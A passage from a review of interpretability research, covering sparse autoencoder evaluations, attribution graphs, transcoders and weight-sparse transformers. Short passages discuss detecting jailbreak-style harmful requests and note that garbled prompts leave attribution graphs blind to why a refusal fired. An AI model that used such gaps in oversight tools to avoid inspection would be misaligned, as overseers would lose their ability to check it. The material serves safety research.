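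Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, but this is mostly true of the soft-frozen version, which is only loosely "random". A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so the soft-frozen directions have room to learn a lot. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had a labelling score above 0.7. Training does improve the features, but the improvement barely shows in some popular scores. On the single-feature test, the frozen encoder scored 0.65, only 0.05 below the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation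 methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has co-written studies of how SAEs learn wrong features, takes a similar view of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he argues that the result more likely shows automated labelling is still poor, and he expects labelling to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. His explanation is plausible, but it also means the high labelling scores published so far are weak evidence for SAEs.

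### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a true list to check the features against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step towards understanding models, SAEs should already make something possible that was hard before. They reported their results in March 2025.

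The baseline was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Its weights are learned from labelled examples so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. Smith and colleagues compared it with detectors that could use only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE detectors to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a linear probe can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, while a few meaningful features should not.

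The detectors were trained on about 4,000 prompts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, text designed to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the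 SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the information was missing from the dictionaries. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation, the probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The drop on unfamiliar prompts, from 0.999 to about 0.95, means the probe would rank the wrong prompt higher in about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000.

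After this, the team gave lower priority to improving SAEs, though it did not call them useless and kept them as one tool among several. The probing result was one reason, along with similar failures reported by other groups. The team also thought that problems such as absorption left SAEs far from finding a standard set of true concepts, if one exists. By December 2025 the team had moved more broadly towards work it could test on concrete safety goals, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

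The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment does not test what SAEs are for. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a detector limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tests whether classifiers in general do better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that the case for this was weak to begin with. Another commenter added that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE that captured the model's concept would then do worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though interpretability researchers should want the model's concept.

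These are good arguments against treating the result as proof that SAE features are wrong, but they don't change the practical conclusion. A developer who has labelled examples of harmful requests should train a linear probe, which takes less compute and works better. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that a small loss would have been acceptable, but that a large gap means SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

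### Probing on 113 datasets

Any single task could suit SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 113 tasks, each a yes-or-no question to answer from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods, such as logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe), would raise the test score of someone who picks whichever method does best on validation data. With plenty of training data, this person would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would fall slightly. The researchers also tried scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, where they thought a small set of meaningful features might help. Adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference on average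 in any of these settings.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why. When their SAE probes and the baselines both read only the last token of each prompt, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while the baselines still read only the last token. Once the baselines could learn which tokens to read, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe this as part of a pattern in which they were misled by promising SAE results until they looked hard for a strong baseline.

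The study also shows how an SAE feature can fail on unfamiliar data. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French versions of the prompts because the feature does not fire on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires in many languages, but users can't assume that other features do. Labels can also be wrong, as with a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

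### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well SAEs detect concepts and change a model's behavior. It used 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts were labels of Gemma Scope features, so each had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it.

For detection, each method had to distinguish text that contains the concept from text that doesn't, and was scored by AUROC. For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

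The simplest baseline that works on activations is *difference-in-means*. It needs no training beyond two averages:

direction = average activation on text with the concept − average activation on text without it

A program detects the concept by measuring how far an activation points along this direction, and steers the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
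|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting the model scored more than five times as high as steering with SAE features. Difference-in-means also beat the SAEs on both tasks, though it also scored poorly on steering. Most methods that steer by changing activations did badly, so poor steering is not specific to SAEs.

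Poor labels seem to explain much of the low detection score. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, instead of relying on its automatic label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but under a different label. They accept that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the result. But even the better-chosen features scored only slightly higher than counting words (0.914), and they steered no better than before.

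Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features with data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature received a tag if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches from each site, chose a steering strength for each feature, and ran the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B. For several sites, the SAE features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. High sparsity, which earlier work had linked to good steering, made little difference.

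Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some SAE features have the effect their label suggests. It's less clear that SAEs have caught up with fine-tuning. AxBench fixed its concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that best matched a feature. They also took their LoRA score from AxBench, which measured it on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, possibly because the new labels are simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model, and think its value is in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

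### Finding things nobody was looking for

All the probing and steering tests start from a concept that somebody has already named. Several researchers think SAEs suit a different job, finding concepts that nobody had thought of. A linear probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of the concept.

Smith and colleagues had one success of this kind. Among the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, they found one for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking punctuation. They fixed this before training the linear probe, so the probe, which outperformed the SAE, also benefited from it. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

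Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar faults in datasets, then found the same faults without SAEs. In a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An SAE feature for punctuation revealed this, but when the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, both methods found mislabelled sentences. But on the sentences where a panel of three language models disagreed with the original label, a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

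The member of the DeepMind team who answered Marks agreed that most of the good applications of SAEs are in discovery and generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether this should be the field's main focus. Another member of the team thought that SAEs resemble clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that need not be the true ones. That researcher also pointed out that methods that never look inside the model might work just as well for generating hypotheses, and would avoid the large amount of upfront work needed to train a dictionary. In one model-auditing exercise that Marks had worked on, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative.

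Marks puts only about 35% of the value of interpretability in discovering problems that nobody expected. He sees more in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". For example, a program that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. Marks and others had used SAE labels to find and remove the gender features in such a program, without needing examples labelled by gender. Somebody later got good results by just deleting gendered words from the text. This made Marks less confident that the approach will work on harder problems, but he still thinks few other methods could even be tried on them.

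### More compute for the wrong target

Sparse dictionary learning fits the bitter lesson in that more compute reliably lowers reconstruction error. But reconstruction is only a proxy for finding accurate and useful features. In the experiments on artificial data, three designs recovered almost none of the features even though they explained two-thirds of the variance. Mathematicians had reason to expect this, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data about equally well.

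The same thing happens on real models. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries with between 16,000 and a million features and found that dictionary size made little difference to how well probes worked. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the improvement was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation between designs. Their post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

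The chess programs that Sutton describes use extra compute directly for winning. When a researcher trains an SAE with ten times as much compute, the extra compute goes into reproducing activations more exactly, which may or may not help anyone detect deception.

AxBench suggests that compute can produce better results when it is used directly on the task. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 and the difference-in-means directions on examples written by a language model. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for each direction cost under a cent. They made data for about 16,000 concepts this way and released dictionaries as large as an SAE's. Because no person labelled the data, these methods also replace human work with computation. Arora, one of the study's two lead authors, had argued a month earlier for using more compute on automatic explanation.

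These directions still need a list of concepts to start from, and AxBench's list came from the labels of SAE features. Wu and colleagues think the two approaches can complement each other. Researchers could use an SAE to find concepts that nobody had listed, then use a method trained on examples to find a better direction for each. That would be a useful role for SAEs, but a much smaller one than listing everything a model represents.

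Garriga-Alonso still calls the reaction against SAEs "an overcorrection". He thinks SAEs already find many simple concepts and could improve a lot with better engineering or a better theory of how models represent concepts. He also says they did not help his own research on small recurrent networks, which he could analyse by hand. He says manual analysis is "still better, but is too expensive at scale".

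## What do attribution graphs show, and how much human reading do they need?

Sparse dictionaries give researchers a list of candidate features. Such a list can show that a model has features for Texas, but not how they help it name the state's capital. Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary sentences was an explanation because it connected the parts it described. An *attribution graph* is an attempt to find such connections by computation, as sparse dictionaries do for features. It is a diagram showing, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output, and by how much.

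Marks and others had already built circuits out of SAE features in 2024. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients, much as attribution patching does, and used these *sparse feature circuits* to find the gender features in the program that guessed professions. But SAE features are awkward to build circuits from, because an SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, not what a layer does to them. There is usually an MLP between two SAE features, so one affects the other through thousands of neurons whose response changes with the input.

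### A readable copy of the MLPs

A *transcoder* is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Dunefsky et al. and Ge et al. introduced transcoders in 2024 and used them to draw graphs for single prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, extended the method with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

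If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features at that layer have the activities

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

and the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU applies each feature's threshold, as in Google DeepMind's SAEs. Training minimises the squared distance between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

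Cross-layer transcoders make the graph shorter because each feature can write to many layers. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature every time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed Copenhagen features only in the first layer.

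Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. They built a *replacement model*, in which the transcoder's output replaces every MLP's output and the attention heads work as before. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's next-token prediction matched the original's about half the time on a varied set of texts. This figure excludes tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, which would have been easier to match.

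### Computing the influences

A copy that disagrees with the original model half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. They freeze the attention patterns, so every head divides its attention among the tokens exactly as it did when the original model processed the prompt. They freeze the rescaling steps in the same way. They then add *error nodes*, which are constants that make up the difference between a real MLP's output at each token and the transcoder's prediction.

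The local model is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. A poor transcoder would match just as well, but with larger error nodes.

Freezing also makes it simple to attribute effects. When the attention pattern is fixed, what a head copies from one token to another is proportional to what it reads, and the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The influence of feature s on feature t is then

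influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight measures how closely the directions that s writes line up with the direction that t reads, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads. A program finds the influences on each node with a backward pass, so the compute needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. Prompt tokens and error nodes also influence features, and all the influences on a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

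In the following example, a node receives input from two features and an error node. The numbers are invented.

| Source | Activity × weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature B | 2 × (−0.2) | −0.4 |
| Error node | constant | 0.6 |
| Total input | | 1.7 |

The absolute values of the influences add up to 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.5, and the error node contributes 0.6 of that, or 24%. A reader can trace the other 76% to labeled features, but can't trace the error's share any further because error nodes have no inputs in the graph.

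The missing 24% can determine whether the node is active. The two features alone supply 1.1, which is not enough to activate it if its threshold is 1.5. Gaps also compound along a path. If the answer and the two features before it on the path each take 24% of their input from errors, only 0.76³, or 44%, of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues report two scores. *Completeness* is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. For a prompt about patent examiners, their graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

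### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program prunes it. It ignores the signs of the connections, scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, and sums the strength of every path from a node to the output. By default it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one connection in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose this cutoff by hand. A smaller graph explains less. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, the default graph with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58.

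People then look at texts that activate each feature, label it, and combine related features into groups called *supernodes*. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one. On another prompt the differences might matter. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, by their outputs and by their connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They also sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

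The published diagrams are even simpler, because the researchers leave out parts they consider boring, such as features that only register that a prompt is about arithmetic. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, so the scores above describe the graphs before anyone edited them.

A graph describes the local copy, so its predictions need testing in the real model. Researchers turn a supernode down, usually past zero to a negative value, and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They keep the attention patterns frozen during the test, which makes a direct link between two features nearly certain to show up, so it is more informative to check whether the effect carries on to later features and the output. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which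 makes success more likely. They often had to push features far beyond their normal values to change the answer, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

### A state capital and a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer or could first identify the state, and the graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin", but the Dallas features also connected directly to the Austin ones.

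When Lindsey and colleagues turned down the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. In the most convincing test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features, then switched these on in the Dallas prompt and turned the Texas features down. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer, so the model uses the intermediate step of identifying the state. The test does not show how much this step and any memorised link each contribute without intervention.

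The other example is a rhyming couplet in which the first line ends in "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break before the second line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model does not plan ahead, and expected it to pick a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

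Turning down the "rabbit" features at that token made the model write a line ending in "habit", and adding a feature for "green" made it write one ending in "green". The same changes at other tokens had no effect. The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like" in the middle of the line, so the model was building a sentence that could end in the chosen word. When the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the added word 70% of the time.

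The 70% result shows that the model can write towards a word already represented at the line break, but not how often it chooses such a word by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had no features for the other words, or the model does not always plan.

### Why most prompts gave no insight

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even the successful cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

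Error nodes can hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, garbled with odd capitals and spelling. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this. This gap matters for safety because people trying to get past a model's safeguards have a reason to write unusual prompts.

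The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be important. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them, so a graph of its answer about the basketball player Michael Jordan leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", so a person had to choose the right comparison.

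Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

### Attention

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made their graphs "essentially useless". For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Haiku's graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one and leaves out what the induction heads did. Manual analysis had already explained that mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

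Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When a user asks what year the Second World War ended and lists 1945 as option B, the graph traces Haiku's answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues' slow manual study of Chinchilla at least found the heads that attend to the correct letter. The graph for the Mary sentences would probably be similarly incomplete, because Wang and colleagues mostly explained where heads attend, and a transcoder covers only the MLPs.

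Explaining attention takes more computation because how much a head attends from one token to another depends on pairs of features, one from each token. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. Haiku's largest transcoder has about 235 features active per token, which allows up to about 55,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of tokens.

In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the result to attribution graphs. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looked for small sets of dimensions that the model writes into tokens and that heads then read to determine where to attend. Neither approach settled why a model attends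 to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, an ICML 2026 paper, still describes the field as lacking tools to explain this, and offers another way to split the query-key comparison into readable components. In May 2026, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool from Anthropic that helps a person investigate attention heads by looking at them.

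### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph covers one prompt, while Wang and colleagues' circuit covers 15 sentence templates. To claim that the model generally finds capitals by first identifying the state, a researcher has to compare many graphs, and the same features don't always reappear. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A person therefore has to judge which features play the same role on different prompts.

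The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so a map of them would describe how features interact in general. Most of that map is hard to read, because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. When Ameisen and colleagues restricted the map to features active on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, most of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for answers ending in 5.

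The sums also gave the researchers a rare chance to check human labels, because they could see exactly when each feature fired, and they found numerous mistakes. Working only from examples of text, they had mislabeled the feature for 6 and 9 as one that detects any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as different kinds of refusal.

### Copies that work differently

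A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output perfectly and still compute it in another way. Consider an MLP with two neurons that adds two inputs, x and y, as long as they are positive. Suppose the training data contains only the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for which the outputs are 1, 1 and 2. A faithful transcoder would have one feature for x and one for y. Another transcoder has these three features, each of which writes its own value to the output:

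- x − y, if that is above 0.5, and otherwise 0
- y − x, if that is above 0.5, and otherwise 0
- x + y, if that is above 1.5, and otherwise 0

The transcoder reproduces all three outputs exactly, with only one feature active each time. Training would favor it because the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for a feature levels off as the feature writes more, so one feature that writes 2 is penalized less than two features that each write 1. A graph for (1, 1) would show a single feature for "both inputs present" and no error node, although the MLP handles the inputs separately. The difference appears only under an intervention, such as halving both inputs, which lowers the MLP's output to 1 and the transcoder's to 0.

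Ameisen and colleagues call this problem *mechanistic unfaithfulness* and suspect that it affects some of their graphs. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model itself does this, the shorter cross-layer graph omits it.

They measured the problem by disturbing the local copy and the real model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the similarity fell with each later layer. In another test, on 20 prompts, the influences in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which nearby features matter, but a much poorer guide to effects many layers away.

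Training larger transcoders with more compute improved their reconstruction of the MLPs and their features' scores on automated interpretability tests. But their responses to perturbations became slightly less faithful to the original model in direction and clearly less faithful in size. Reconstruction error was an imperfect target for SAEs, and for transcoders it can improve even as their mechanism becomes less like the original model's.

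### Can a program do the reading?

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the structure of transcoders to automate some of the labelling. Its first method, WeightLens, works from a feature's weights, without a collection of text or a language model to write descriptions. It lists the words in the model's vocabulary that align most strongly with the direction the feature reads, and adds the words of earlier features that have unusually large weights into this one. It then runs each word through the model and keeps those that activate the feature.

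WeightLens suits features that respond to a particular word wherever it appears, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues say it matches or beats existing methods on them. The abstract features in the middle layers depend on context, so a list of words is not enough to describe them.

CircuitLens, their second method, is meant for those features. Ordinary automated labelling does not show the language model what made a feature fire. CircuitLens traces the activation back through the attention heads and hides the words that did not contribute. It then groups the passages by the earlier features and heads that caused the activation, so a feature with two unrelated triggers gets two groups. A language model describes each group and then merges the descriptions. CircuitLens also samples passages across the whole range of activity, which should help avoid labels that fit only a feature's strongest activations.

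Both methods label one feature at a time. CircuitLens automatically groups the passages that activate a single feature, whereas a person reading an attribution graph groups features that play the same role on one prompt. Which differences between features can be ignored depends on what the reader wants to explain, so descriptions of the individual features are not enough to decide how to group them.

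### What still takes a person's time

Outside researchers can now run most of the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for tracing circuits in popular open models, with a display on Neuronpedia. The library computes the graph and lets users view and annotate it and change feature values. It needs a trained transcoder for the model, which releases such as Gemma Scope 2 provide for some models.

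| Step | What does the work | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training the transcoder | Computation, once per model | Estimated 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for Gemma 2 9B |
| Computing and pruning a graph | Computation, for every prompt | Grows with the number of active features |
| Labelling features | Programs can draft, people correct | Mistakes are common even on arithmetic |
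| Grouping features | People | No automatic method covered every case |
| Testing the explanation | People design tests, computation runs them | Takes extra time after reading |

The training estimates are from Ameisen and colleagues, who assumed a larger transcoder and more text for the bigger model. The estimates are modest for a company that trains models, and each transcoder can be reused for every later prompt.

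Reading an attribution graph is quicker than manual circuit analysis. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, which they contrast with starting a research project from scratch. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of tens of words, and notes that modern models reason over thousands.

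Those hours are for successful graphs. If unsuccessful graphs took as long to read, and one in four gave insight, each useful graph would take four to eight hours. Every new prompt needs its own reading, so by the labour argument against manual analysis, attribution graphs reduce the work per explanation, but the total still grows with the number of things to explain.

More computation could even increase the amount people have to read. In the "during" experiment, features became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a person has to recognise more of them as doing the same job. Ameisen and colleagues could get more general features from a smaller transcoder, but it would capture less of what the model computes.

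## Can models be trained so that their circuits are small enough to read?

A transcoder is a readable copy of part of a model, but it can work differently from the original. Another option is to train a model whose own circuits are simple, which removes the need for a copy. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the running total). A *weight-sparse transformer* is a language model trained with most of its weights held at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons and channels.

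### Training and pruning

After every training step, a program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts out dense, and the program gradually keeps fewer weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also zeroes about three-quarters of the activations. Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code that OpenAI's larger language models had written.

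They then made up 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. They divided the network much more finely than Wang and colleagues, who worked with whole attention heads. Here a node is a single neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. A connection is a single nonzero weight. The search gives every node an on–off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

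task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data, whatever the input. The circuit must reach a task loss of 0.15, which is what a model would get by giving the right answer a probability of about 86% every time. The switches are the same for every prompt in the task, so one circuit covers them all, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt.

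### A circuit that closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and text that opens with a double mark must close with a double one. For this task, the search and some tidying by hand left 12 nodes and 9 connections, which do the task almost perfectly. They work in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One of them, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
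2. In layer 10, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head attends to wherever the key is large, which is the opening mark. It copies the classifier's value from there to the last token. A positive value favours a closing double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel together have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could find the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

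Their circuit for nested lists is messier but gives better evidence that the explanation is right. The model has to distinguish the end of a flat list from the end of a list inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. Because longer text dilutes the average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. But the main parts of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task.

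Each of the three circuits that OpenAI's researchers interpreted took about a day of a researcher's time, including checks by patching. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple. Their summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### What readability costs

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Gao and colleagues also report how circuit size and capability (how well the model predicts ordinary code) respond to different changes:

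| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same model size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger model, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

The second row is the most encouraging for the bitter lesson, because scale makes models both better and easier to read. The third row is less encouraging, since more training made the models better but harder to read. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

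The sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is because AI chips are fastest at multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose cores that can handle scattered weights. Training also computes an update for every weight, then discards most of the updates. Gao and colleagues expect improvements, but they argue that even chips built for scattered weights could not match those built for dense weights, and that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

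Limiting how many neurons are active may be a more efficient way to make a model readable than limiting its weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Its neurons scored 0.866 on automated labelling, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. By their fitted formula, cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the loss the same requires an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide. On 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit covers a single prompt and contains only MLP neurons, so it doesn't explain attention.

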